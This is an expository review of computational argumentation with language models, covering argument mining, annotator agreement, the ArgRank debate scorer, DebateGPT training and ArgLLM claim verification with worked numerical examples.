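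Some researchers use finer labels, which preserve more information but give annotators more ways to disagree. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) proposes 14 types of relation and acknowledges that labelling by hand is subjective and may be inconsistent. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) has language models classify how a passage establishes its claim, for example by applying a rule, drawing a comparison with a parallel case, or showing that denying the claim is untenable.

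### What the sentences leave unsaid

Many links between sentences depend on unstated premises. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024), in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, give the example "A baby should not come into the world unwanted" as support for "Abortion should be legal". This assumes that banning abortion leads to unwanted births and that preventing them is a good enough reason to keep abortion legal. Someone who rejects either premise might say the first sentence gives no support, so a label has to reflect either what the speaker intended or what the reader accepts.

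An attack can also be a question. The same paper's prompt includes an objection to the claim that ChatGPT will reach human-level general intelligence before 2030, phrased as a question about where the system would get its own goals. A question can't be true or false, so strictly speaking it can't contradict anything. This one attacks the claim through its implied answer, that there is nowhere the goals could come from.

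Context can even reverse a label. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), Alfano, Greco and colleagues analyse a short debate in which one party says a carbon tax reduces emissions. They label "A carbon tax increases costs for households and firms" as an attack on this claim. But higher costs are part of how such a tax reduces emissions, so they give no reason to doubt the claim. The sentence instead attacks the unstated conclusion that the country should introduce the tax.

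The paper also gives a third argument, that the revenue can pay for renewable energy, and a rule for calculating strengths. If the costs count as an attack, the emissions claim has a final strength of 0.71 out of 1. Without that link its strength would be 0.82, and if the costs counted as support it would be 0.90.

Links also vary in strength. "The roof leaks" is a much stronger attack than "The expert was in a hurry". Alfano and colleagues give each link a number between 0 and 1, based partly on the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own output, and ArgRank uses NLI scores as link weights. These numbers largely measure how confident a model is in its label, not how much the objection matters. For example, a model could be certain that the expert's hurry counts against the report, but only a little.

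### From a text to a graph

Alfano and colleagues divide the work of turning text into a graph, which researchers call argument mining, into four steps:

1. Split the text into pieces.
2. Classify each piece, for example as a claim or a premise.
3. Find the pairs of pieces that have a link, and its direction.
4. Decide whether each link is an attack or a support.

Sentences can be hard to split into separate statements. "The roof is sound because the expert, whom the seller paid, said so" contains a claim, a reason and an attack on the step from the reason to the claim. If a program keeps the sentence whole as a single node, it doesn't record the attack separately. To split the sentence, the program has to rewrite the pieces, since "said so" means nothing on its own.

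Concessions cause a similar problem. In "Admittedly the seller paid the expert, but two other experts agree", the speaker mentions an objection to answer it. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* prompts the models to ignore such concessions and classify whatever establishes the main claim. That makes sense for classifying a whole passage, but an argument graph should include both the objection and the reply.

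The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of arguments. One of the European Parliament debates contains 198 arguments. Even if speakers can only attack or support earlier arguments, that leaves 19,503 pairs to check. A program that wrongly links 1% of them adds about 195 false arrows. Baba and Chudziak reduce the number of pairs by comparing only pieces from the same paragraph, which works for short essays but would miss a reply that comes ten speeches later. They also start from pieces that people have already marked, so their results don't include errors from splitting the text.

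### Language models as labellers

Gorur and colleagues tested how well language models of that time could classify whether one text attacked or supported another. They used pairs from ten datasets, whose sources included student essays, online debates and a 1960 presidential campaign, and gave each model four labelled examples. For comparison, they trained a separate copy of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on each dataset and used the copy that did best on the others.

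The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of real attacks (or supports) that a model finds with the share of its reported ones that are real.

| Model | Support | Attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74 | 61 | 68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 76 | 49 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 65 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (compressed) | 84 | 63 | 73 |
| Llama 2 70B (compressed) | 84 | 66 | 75 |

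The largest model did best overall, but its score on individual datasets ranged from 68 to 96. Some of the variation comes from the datasets. One contains only examples of support, so a model that always answers "support" would get a perfect score. A compressed version of Llama 2 13B, which tends to overuse that label, had the highest score there (94) but an attack score of only 5 on the campaign speeches. Another dataset only records whether a sentence is for or against a topic. To get a relation between two texts, the researchers compared each sentence with a statement such as "abortion is good", although someone can support legal abortion without believing that abortion is good.

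The models also could not answer "neither", an option that Gorur and colleagues acknowledge most real applications would need. The option's importance is clear from the student essays, where Llama 2 70B scored 94 on supports and 52 on attacks without it. Baba and Chudziak used the same collection of essays and a much newer model, Gemini 2.5, but included pairs with no link, which made up two thirds of the test. Their best system scored only 63 on supports and 43 on attacks.

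In that system, Gemini 2.5 Flash first estimated the probability of each label. If no label reached 70%, two copies of the model argued for the two likeliest labels, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro made the decision. The system's average score over the three labels was 58.5, compared with 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a debate. This lead is very small, and the researchers chose the 70% threshold using results from the same test pairs. Holding a debate about every pair corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong.

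The attack score is also imprecise, because the test contained only 42 attacks among 2,407 pairs. A model that found half of these attacks and reported 35 false ones would score 43, and more than half of the attacks in its graph would be false.

*The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) reports much higher F1 scores, 79 and 81, with the same three labels on a different collection of texts. Only about 40% of its pairs had no link, and the researchers created these by sampling pieces that the original annotators had not connected. In most documents a far larger share of pairs has no link, which makes the task harder. Suppose a program detects 80% of real links but also links 20% of unrelated pairs. Then 86% of the links it reports are real if 60% of the pairs have a real link, but only 31% are real if 10% of the pairs do.

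Newer models do better on the simpler task of labelling a sentence as for or against a thesis. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on texts from debate websites, all of which were for or against. On a collection that also contained sentences with no argument, it was right 78.0% of the time. Always answering "no argument" there would have been right 56% of the time. The models often missed implied criticism, and rewording the instructions changed some of their answers. Combining the answers to four differently worded prompts, among other techniques, typically raised accuracy by 2 to 8 points.

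Trouble detecting implied criticism is a serious weakness when building graphs, because undercutting attacks are often implied. *LLMs for Argument Mining* (Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2025) reports related problems when models matched online comments to a list of known arguments, with systematic errors on long, nuanced or emotional comments.

### When people disagree about the labels

All these scores treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree about the labels. Cunningham and colleagues had three experts on European Union politics label 481 pairs of arguments from parliamentary debates as attack, support or neither. Two experts labelled each pair, and the third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on 76.6% of the pairs.

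Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two annotators agree on 76.6% of pairs and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.166/0.4 = 0.42. In this study, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, depending on the annotators and the topic. The collection on which GPT-5.2 was right 78.0% of the time has a kappa of 0.72, perhaps because its annotators only compared each sentence with a fixed topic.

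The best model on the parliamentary pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the final labels 74% of the time. The experts' 76.6% measures how often two experts agreed with each other, so it can't be compared directly with the model's score. If the third expert always sided with one of the other two, an average expert matched the final label on 88% of the pairs (all of the 76.6%, plus half of the rest). Comparing this with the model's 74% favours the experts, because their own labels helped determine the final ones. A fair comparison would need an expert who had no part in setting the labels.

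Even careful experts may disagree this much, because one may supply an unstated premise that another doesn't, and both readings may be reasonable. A program could preserve the disagreement by recording that two of three annotators chose "attack", instead of storing only the majority label.

### Labels that don't transfer

Training a model on existing datasets can make it worse at labelling a new one. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained on eight datasets of argument relations labelled only 21% of the same parliamentary pairs correctly. Random guessing among three labels would get 33% right, so the training had probably taught the model to use the labels in ways that didn't fit these debates. Model size may also have mattered, since the models that did well were larger and had no special training.

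Adding two examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 68% to 69% but lowered that of Qwen3 30B from 64% to 45%. One example showed an attack and the other showed support, which may have led Qwen3 to report links between unrelated arguments.

Datasets differ even in what they count as an argument. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) compares 17 datasets that label sentences as arguments or not. Most define arguments in terms of claims, but some treat a claim as a conclusion and others as a stance on a topic. One counts comparisons between products or programming languages as arguments. Fewer than 2% of the sentences in a dataset from Wikipedia are labeled as arguments, compared with 83% in one from online debates.

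The researchers trained four models of RoBERTa's generation on these datasets. All four did well on familiar datasets and much worse on unfamiliar ones, partly because they had learned which topic words tended to appear in arguments. Training on several datasets together helped. The study doesn't cover attack and support relations, or large language models, but a model that has learned to associate "abortion" with arguments would probably also learn shortcuts for labelling relations.

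### Whether a model's own labels are enough

A developer might reply that the labels don't have to match anyone's definition as long as the final ranking is accurate. People disagree on a quarter of the pairs, so their labels aren't a firm standard anyway. If a graph built from a model's own labels picks the right answer more often than a vote does on the kind of questions the developer cares about, that is a good reason to use it for picking answers.

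However, accurate results may not be due to the graph. A model that would already answer that the rice is safe may label every argument to fit that answer, and the graph then only returns the model's first answer, including any mistake in it. A developer can test for this by shuffling the attack and support labels and recalculating the ranking. If the accuracy hardly changes, the links contribute little. Replacing the model's labels with human ones on a sample of questions would show how much its labelling errors affect the results.

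Labelling errors can also stay hidden until someone adds new information. In the rice example, a model that misses both attacks produces a graph without arrows. Safe is accepted in this graph, as it is in the correct one, so a test that checked only this answer would rate the two graphs equally good. If someone then finds that the refrigerator was broken, this attacks Cold. In the correct graph, Cold is now rejected, so Spores is accepted again and Safe is rejected. In the graph without the original arrows, Safe is still accepted because nothing connects it to the temperature.

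The labels matter even more if someone reads the graph as an explanation. To check how faithfully language models summarise debates, Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 build graphs of the debates and of the summaries. One proposal, to continue a programme to improve regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the graph of the debate and 0.54 in the graph of Claude Sonnet's summary, which suggests the summary preserved the balance of opinion fairly well.

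The attacks in the summary's graph include a complaint that governments hesitate over energy policy and a remark that state aid wastes money, neither of which is clearly an objection to the programme. Although the numbers look plausible, a citizen who used this graph to learn why members of parliament opposed the proposal could come away with reasons they never gave. Cunningham and colleagues leave to future work whether language models extract faithful graphs.

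## ArgRank: scoring debaters by a graph of their statements

ArgRank scores each side in a debate by building a graph of the debaters' statements. It comes from *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, an online book that Bricman, Feeney and Bezou Vrakatseli announced in July 2023. The scores rank the debaters, and the project also used the scores as rewards to train the language model DebateGPT.

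### Why coherence

Bricman and colleagues build on a view from argumentation theory that a position is reasonable if no opponent can undermine it in a structured dialogue. A proof, by contrast, shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, which doesn't settle a dispute if the other side rejects those premises. But the dialogue approach also has a problem when there are no agreed premises, because an opponent could undermine any position just by contradicting it.

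The book therefore requires the challenge to be coherent too. Someone who denies that the rice is safe needs statements that support one another and hold up against replies. This idea comes from coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Bricman and colleagues also wanted scores that change gradually. Dung's theory only accepts or rejects arguments, so a model in training would get no credit for making a slightly better one.

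### From statements to scores

ArgRank has five steps.

1. Make every statement a node.
2. For each ordered pair of statements, have an NLI model produce raw scores for entailment (*E*), contradiction (*C*) and neither.
3. Turn the first two scores into a link weight with a softmax, $w=e^{E}/(e^{E}+e^{C})$. A weight near 0 means attack, and a weight near 1 means support.
4. Run PageRank on the graph to give each statement a number called its authority.
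5. Average the authority of each party's statements.

The third step discards the score for "neither". Suppose the raw scores are 1 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 6 for neither. The NLI model then assigns a 99% probability to the first statement neither entailing nor contradicting the second, but the link gets a weight of 0.88, which ArgRank treats as strong support. Separately, many attacks contradict nothing, so an NLI model isn't designed to find them.

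PageRank is the method Google originally used to rank web pages. A page has high authority if pages with high authority link to it. With *N* statements, the authority of statement *v* is

$$R(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\neq v}R(u)\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_{x\neq u}w_{ux}}.$$

The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85, so each statement passes on 85% of its authority to the others in proportion to its link weights. All statements share the remaining 15% equally.

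*“PageRank” for Argument Relevance* (2017) had already applied PageRank to arguments. It rates an argument by which other arguments reuse its conclusion as a premise, and the ratings correlated with people's judgements of relevance. Reusing a conclusion is always a form of support, but ArgRank also has to represent attacks.

Suppose party 1 makes two statements, "The rice is safe to eat" (Safe) and "The refrigerator was cold enough to stop bacteria" (Cold). Party 2 replies, "Bacteria multiplied in the rice" (Growth). The NLI model gives these link weights:

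| From | To Safe | To Cold | To Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cold | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |
| Growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

The weights from Safe and from Cold already add up to 1. Those from Growth add up to only 0.2, so they are scaled up to 0.5 each. PageRank starts every statement at 1/3. After one round, Safe has 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.9/3 + 0.5/3) = 0.447. Repeating this until the numbers stop changing gives the final authorities.

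| | Safe | Cold | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.447 | 0.418 | 0.135 |
| After two rounds | 0.427 | 0.411 | 0.161 |
| Final | 0.431 | 0.411 | 0.158 |

Party 1 averages 0.421 and party 2 has 0.158. According to the book, the parties' ratings add up to 1, but averages do so only if each party makes a single statement. Rescaled to add up to 1, the ratings are 73% for party 1 and 27% for party 2.

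### Attacks that work like support

Growth attacks both of party 1's statements. If it supported both with weights of 0.9, it would still split what it passes on equally between them, and no score would change. PageRank only uses the relative sizes of a statement's outgoing weights, so a statement that attacks everything passes on as much authority as one that supports everything.

The division that causes this is part of standard PageRank. NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, divides each node's outgoing weights by their sum before it calculates scores. Bricman and colleagues write that they use PageRank "as-is" and that it preserves the total amount of authority. Without the division, a statement with low weights would pass on too little authority, and the total would shrink.

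In the shortest possible debate, with one statement on each side, the NLI model doesn't affect the scores. Each statement has only one outgoing link, which carries everything the statement passes on, so both parties get 50% whatever they say.

*PageRank as an Argumentation Semantics* (Albini, Baroni and colleagues, 2020), which treats every link as a support, describes a related problem. An argument can lose strength merely because its supporter also supports something else. In the rice example, Safe receives 90% of the strength that Cold passes on. If party 1 adds another statement that Cold supports with a weight of 0.9, Safe's share falls to 47%, although Cold is as good a reason for Safe as before. The paper also shows how to describe PageRank as a graph in which the links from one argument attack each other, because they compete for its strength. This makes the scores easier to explain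 but doesn't change them.

They also point out that PageRank, used in this way, ignores attacks, so an argument with attackers and no supporters keeps its base score. ArgRank records an attack as a low weight, so the attack counts as a small amount of support. It can lower a statement's authority only by sending more authority to other statements, which may not include the one the attack is meant to defend. Suppose Cold is neutral, with weights of 0.5, towards Safe, Growth and an irrelevant remark about where the rice was grown. Each gets a third of the authority Cold passes on. If Cold instead attacks Growth with a weight of 0.1, Growth's share drops to 9%, and Safe and the remark get 45% each. In Dung's theory, by contrast, an attack on Growth defends only the arguments that Growth attacks.

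These calculations assume that a statement doesn't link to itself. Adding a link with a weight of 1 from each statement to itself would make attacks and supports differ, but in the wrong direction. Growth would have an authority of 0.32 if it attacked both of party 1's statements and 0.15 if it supported them, because a statement with weaker links to others would return more of its authority to itself. ArgRank would then reward the contrarian strategy it was meant to prevent. Albini and colleagues leave out self-links for a similar reason, since people could use them to manipulate a web page's ranking.

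A better repair is to divide each weight by the number of other statements instead of by the sum of the weights. In the rice example, party 1 would then get 58% if Growth attacked its statements and 64% if Growth supported them. Authority would no longer be preserved, but rescaling the final scores corrects this. Even then, a statement could never score lower by being attacked than by having no link at all.

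### Contradiction, repetition and falsehood

In the rice example, party 2 contradicts party 1 with a single statement, Growth, and loses badly, as the book intends. Suppose party 2 replaces Growth with denials of both of party 1's statements, "The refrigerator was too warm to stop bacteria" and "The rice is not safe to eat". If a cold refrigerator supports the claim that the rice is safe, then unsafe rice supports the claim that the refrigerator was too warm. An NLI model that scores these two inferences alike, and treats contradictions between the parties alike, will produce a symmetric graph. Each party then gets 50%, so a party can tie by denying everything its opponent says.

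Repeating a statement raises a party's score more than that. With one statement on each side, the result is 50–50. If party 2 makes its statement twice, the two copies support each other with weights of 0.9, and all the links between the parties have weights of 0.1, party 2's score rises to 78%. A third copy raises it to only 80%, because ArgRank averages over each party's statements.

Repetition still helps when both parties get the same number of turns, as they would in a fair debate. Suppose party 1 gives two separate reasons for throwing the rice away, "The rice smells sour" and "The refrigerator's thermometer shows 12 °C", while party 2 says twice that the rice was frozen all week. Neither of party 1's statements implies the other, so the links between them have weights of 0.5. With the other weights as before, party 2 wins by 58% to 42%. Two independent reasons are usually better evidence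 than the same reason twice, but ArgRank scores the repetition higher because it is more coherent.

A rule against exact repeats wouldn't solve this. Party 2 could say "The rice was frozen all week" and "Nobody took the rice out of the freezer this week". If both are false and support each other with weights of 0.9, the calculation gives the same result.

This is an old objection to coherentism, and Bricman and colleagues' partial answer is that ArgRank can include facts that belong to neither party. Statements that conflict with those facts should score lower. Suppose the graph includes the fact that the rice spent the week in a refrigerator at 12 °C. The edges from this fact to party 1's statements have weights of 0.9 (support), and those to party 2's statements have weights of 0.1 (contradiction). The edges to the fact have weights of 0.5 (neutral) from party 1's statements and 0.1 from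 party 2's.

| Graph | Party 1 (true statements) | Party 2 (false statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fact | 42% | 58% |
| With the fact as an ordinary node | 53% | 47% |
| With the 15% share going only to the fact | 64% | 36% |

A single fact changes the winner here, but only by a narrow margin, because PageRank treats it like any other node. The last row uses a NetworkX option that lets a user choose which nodes receive the 15% of authority that PageRank normally divides equally. This seems sensible when the facts are reliable, but it gives up part of the book's original idea, because the facts then serve as the agreed premises that ArgRank was supposed to work without.

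### Tests of the NLI models and of ArgRank

Bricman and colleagues tested a family of NLI models with 22 to 304 million parameters on two patterns of inference. Both start from a sentence such as "If the dog detects an intruder, the dog barks." The valid pattern adds that the dog is silent and concludes that it has detected nobody. The other, a fallacy called denying the antecedent, adds that the dog has detected nobody and concludes that it is silent. Each pattern had a hundred examples, and the models had to give the valid ones higher support.

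The researchers measured this by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen valid example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would give 0.5. The smallest model scored about 0.7 and the largest about 0.48, though the researchers had expected larger models to do better.

They then added and removed negations to make new examples of the same patterns, such as a dog that barks only when there is no intruder. All the models scored close to chance on these, probably because they had judged whether the sentences made sense together without following the logic. Leaving out the "if" sentence even improved the larger models' results, perhaps because those models already associated barking with intruders.

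For denying the antecedent, the correct NLI label is "neutral", but the researchers used ArgRank's weights, which discard the neutral score. The test may therefore have missed some fallacies that the models labelled correctly.

The premise of an invalid inference can also be good evidence for its conclusion. Suppose a dog always barks when it detects an intruder, which happens on 20% of nights, and barks on 10% of other nights. Learning that it hasn't detected an intruder raises the probability that it doesn't bark from 72% to 90%. A debate scorer should count that as support. The results on the reworded examples are more worrying, because they suggest that the models' judgments depend little on which claims a speaker says follow from which.

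To test the whole method, the researchers used ChatGPT to generate 35 two-party debates of about five rounds each. Three team members who hadn't helped generate the debates picked the winners, and the majority verdict counted as correct. ArgRank agreed with 19 of the 35 verdicts (54%). Random guessing would do at least as well 37% of the time.

The researchers compared ArgRank with ASPIC+, a formal system that builds arguments from premises and rules and then applies Dung's theory to them. ASPIC+ matched 80% of the verdicts. However, someone had to translate every debate into formal arguments by hand and decide which premises and rules to prefer when they conflicted. If one forecaster predicts sun and another rain, ASPIC+ can't choose between them until someone specifies which is more trustworthy. Some of the 80% therefore reflects human judgement about who should win. The result suggests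 that a graph can represent these debates well enough to find the winner, but it doesn't show that a program could find the winner without human input.

The NLI model's weights, PageRank and the averaging could each have caused ArgRank's poor result, and the result alone doesn't show which did. Running ArgRank on human-labelled links, or running another rule on the NLI weights, would have helped separate these causes.

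### DebateGPT

DebateGPT is a language model trained to get high ArgRank scores. In each round of training, it wrote whole debates, playing all the parties. A program randomly chose the number of parties, turns and neutral facts. ArgRank then scored the parties, and training made the statements of high-scoring parties more likely and those of low-scoring parties less likely. The next round used the updated model, so DebateGPT's opponents improved as it did.

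The program also varied the parties' goals by making each party's reward depend partly on the others' scores. For example, if a party scores 0.8 with a weight of 1.1 and its rival scores 0.2 with a weight of −0.3, the party's reward is 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. A positive weight on another party's score would reward the party for helping an ally.

Bricman and colleagues expected this training to produce something like a lawyer, able to make the best case for whichever side it is given. They were not especially worried about deceptive arguments, because they wanted to compare how hard each position is to defend when both have equally skilled advocates. That comparison depends on the judge. If the judge rewards repetition, both advocates will learn to repeat themselves, and the score will be a poor measure of which position is easier to defend.

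The trained model won 38 of 64 debates (59%) against the original. If the two were equally good, it would win at least 38 about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of improvement. ArgRank was presumably also the judge. If so, the wins would show that the model had learned to raise its ArgRank score, which could be over-optimisation as easily as better arguing.

In another test, four versions of GPT-2, an older language model, each debated every other version 16 times. The researchers calculated Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength used in chess.

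| Parameters | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 124 million | 770 |
| 355 million | 1,066 |
| 774 million | 922 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,242 |

These ratings imply that the largest model would beat the smallest 94% of the time, so ArgRank probably detects some difference between strong and weak models. That difference may only be that larger models stay on topic and contradict themselves less. ArgRank might not help to choose between two fluent debaters.

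A better test of debate training is whether it helps a judge reach the right answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) ran this test on reading-comprehension questions with known answers, so it could measure whether debaters who got better at persuading the judge also informed it better. The debaters also trained against themselves, but the judge was a language model trained to give calibrated probabilities. Its verdicts became more accurate when the debaters had learned to win. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not produced a significant improvement.

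### The wiggle-room test

A developer can also test a scorer on questions without known answers by looking for the highest-scoring arguments for a claim and for its opposite. If both score high, the scorer has "wiggle room", and a high score is little evidence that the conclusion is true. For example, the developer could collect all arguments that score at least 80% of the best score found and check whether any of their conclusions contradict each other.

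Suppose a scorer rates the best argument that the rice is safe at 0.9 out of 1 and the best argument that it is unsafe at 0.85. A debater assigned the unsafe side could have done nearly as well, so the 0.9 is less reassuring than it might seem to someone who sees only the first argument. It would be more reassuring if the best opposing argument scored 0.3.

ArgRank's scores are relative, so two opposing parties can't both score highly in the same debate. The test therefore requires two debates, the second with the sides swapped. In the earlier example, the party that repeated itself won by 58% to 42%. If the other party repeats itself instead, and the link weights follow the same pattern, the result is reversed. A debater can therefore win for either conclusion by repeating itself, so ArgRank fails the test, at least when the graph contains no neutral facts.

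A scorer can pass the test and still be untrustworthy. One that gives 0.9 to every argument that food is unsafe and 0.1 to every argument that it is safe has no wiggle room, but it is useless for deciding what to eat. The result also depends on how thorough the search is, since a weak model may miss a convincing argument for a false claim that a stronger model would find easily. The search should therefore use debaters at least as capable as those the scorer will judge.

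Developers can apply the same idea to the choice of scorer. They might require a scorer to agree with people on simple arguments, ignore repetition and give the same result when the parties exchange names. If two scorers meet these requirements but favour opposite conclusions, the requirements aren't strict enough to show which one to trust. One AI system could propose scorers while others earn rewards for finding contradictory arguments that a scorer rates highly. This would find exploitable flaws before anyone used the scores for training, but it would miss a bias that consistently favours the same wrong answer.

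## ArgLLMs: scoring a claim by the arguments for and against it

ArgRank records an attack as weak support, and its scores only compare the parties within one debate. Argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs) score a single claim, and attacks lower its strength. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps.

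1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, or returns nothing if it finds no valid argument. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of these two, which makes six in all.
2. The model rates each argument between 0% and 100%. This rating is the argument's base score, its strength before anyone counts its own attackers and supporters. The claim also has a base score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence that the claim is true.
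3. A gradual semantics, which is a rule for computing final strengths from base scores and links, gives the strength of the claim. If it is above 0.5, the program labels the claim true.

The program prompts the model separately for supporting and attacking arguments, so it doesn't have to classify them afterwards. However, the model may still write an argument that does neither.

The rating prompt covers both how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and how accurate the argument is. An argument that is certainly true but barely relevant should therefore get a low score, as the formula requires. But a reader can't tell from a rating of 30% whether the model scored the argument low for accuracy or only for relevance.

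### The DF-QuAD formula

The main experiments use DF-QuAD, a gradual semantics that Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) for complicated decisions with several conflicting parties. It first combines the supporters' strengths $s_i$ into one number and the attackers' strengths $a_j$ into another:

$$v_s=1-\prod_i(1-s_i),\qquad v_a=1-\prod_j(1-a_j).$$

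If there are no supporters, $v_s$ is 0, and likewise for attackers. A claim with base score $v_0$ then has the strength

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0+(1-v_0)(v_s-v_a)&\text{if }v_s\ge v_a,\\[2pt] v_0-v_0\,(v_a-v_s)&\text{if }v_a>v_s.\end{cases}$$

If the supporters are stronger, the claim's score moves from its base score towards 1, and the difference $v_s-v_a$ determines how much of that distance it covers. If the attackers are stronger, the score moves towards 0 in the same way.

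The paper's main example is the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain." The model Mixtral wrote a supporting argument, that Kepler's works were once controversial, and rated it 0.85. It rated the attacking argument 0.70. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575.

The paper reports a final score of 0.75, which implies a base score of about 0.71. Mixtral's own confidence would then have been enough to label the claim true, and the two arguments raised the score by only 0.04. The paper contrasts this verdict with the "false" Mixtral gave when it was asked directly or told to reason step by step, but most of the difference seems to come from asking for a confidence score instead of an answer.

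The attacking argument should also have a much lower score. It begins "Without access to precise historical records", so it only points out that evidence is missing. Missing evidence counts against the claim only if a ban would probably have left records and someone has looked for them. If the attacking argument scored 0.10, the claim's strength from a neutral start would be 0.875.

In a deeper graph, the program calculates the strengths of the outermost arguments first. Suppose someone replies to the attacking argument that missing records don't show there was no ban, and this reply gets a score of 0.80. The attacker's strength falls from 0.70 to 0.70 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.14, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.14) = 0.855.

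### How much the arguments add to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of 500 claims, half of them true, which they made from existing questions and answers. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams. They used seven models: Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also tested GPT-4o, but only on MedClaim.

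The comparison includes three simpler methods. One asks the model whether the claim is true, another asks for its confidence and answers "true" above 50%, and the third, chain-of-thought, has the model reason step by step before it answers. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the seven models, with GPT-4o in its own column.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | GPT-4o, MedClaim |
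|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 85 |
| Confidence in the claim | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 | 82 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 | 85 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, 2 arguments | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 | 74 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, 6 arguments | 67.4 | 61.4 | 55.9 | 76 |
| ArgLLM, confidence as start, 2 arguments | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 | 83 |
| ArgLLM, confidence as start, 6 arguments | 72.9 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 80 |

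Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought. That is roughly true when the model's confidence is the starting score. But with a neutral starting score and two arguments, ArgLLMs did worse than chain-of-thought for every model on every dataset.

The confidence method and the ArgLLM that starts from the model's confidence use the same prompt to get that number, so comparing them shows most clearly what the arguments add. Adding two arguments raises average accuracy by 1.1 points on TruthfulClaim and 0.7 on StrategyClaim, but lowers it by 1.0 on MedClaim. The researchers had chosen their prompts by testing Mistral and Mixtral on other claims from TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim, and those two models gained 2.3 points on average on these datasets. There was no average gain across the other 18 combinations of model and dataset.

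This is partly because the arguments rarely have much room to change the verdict. If a model starts with 90% confidence in a claim, the attacker's score has to exceed the supporter's by at least 0.44 to bring the strength down to 0.5. A model that is already confident probably won't rate the opposing argument that much higher than the supporting one.

When a claim starts at a neutral score and has one argument on each side, its label depends only on which argument the model rated higher. Any sensible gradual semantics would return the same label. The accuracy of this version therefore measures how well a model can tell true claims from false ones by rating one argument on each side. GPT-4o scored 74% on the medical claims this way, and 85% when the researchers simply asked it whether each claim was true. This is probably because a capable model can write a convincing argument for a false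 claim, which is the "wiggle room" problem again.

Freedman and colleagues value the method more for its explanations than for its accuracy. The reasoning a model writes before an answer may have little to do with how it reached that answer, but an ArgLLM's verdict is calculated from the arguments and scores that the user sees. This advantage applies only to the last step, because the graph doesn't explain why the model rated an argument at 0.70 or began with 71% confidence in the claim. Starting the claim at 0.5 removes the most important unexplained number, but with two arguments it lowers accuracy by about five and a half points on average.

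### Where the base scores come from

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurate ArgLLMs were when the scores came from several different methods of measuring a model's uncertainty. Asking the model directly for the scores did better than considerably more complex methods.

That result doesn't make the final strength a probability. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which applies similar graphs to decisions about AI-generated descriptions of data, calls its strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". Under its formula, an argument with no attackers or supporters gets a strength between 0.50, for a base score of 0, and 0.73. DF-QuAD leaves such an argument at its base score, but a strength of 0.575 still doesn't mean that 57.5% of claims with that strength are true.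 A developer would have to check that on claims with known answers.

### Contesting a verdict

A user who disagrees with an ArgLLM's verdict can change a base score or add an argument, and the program recalculates the verdict. A user can also object to a chatbot's answer, but the objection may have no effect, or a bad one may change the answer. Freedman and colleagues give an example of such a correction to an ArgLLM from StrategyClaim, where Mixtral labelled a true claim false. The attacking argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score from 0.9 to 0.5 changed the verdict to true.

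They also prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument that favours the claim, or raising the score of one, never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with an argument against the claim never increases it. An argument favours the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and counts against it if the number is odd. For example, the reply about missing records favours the Kepler claim because it attacks an argument that attacks the claim.

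The proof follows a change in an argument's strength along the path to the claim. If an argument gets stronger, whatever it supports gets stronger or stays the same, and whatever it attacks gets weaker or stays the same. Each attack therefore reverses the direction of the change, and an even number of reversals cancels out. The proof requires that every argument have only one path to the claim. An argument that supports the claim but also attacks another argument supporting it has two paths, so raising its score could raise or lower the claim's score.

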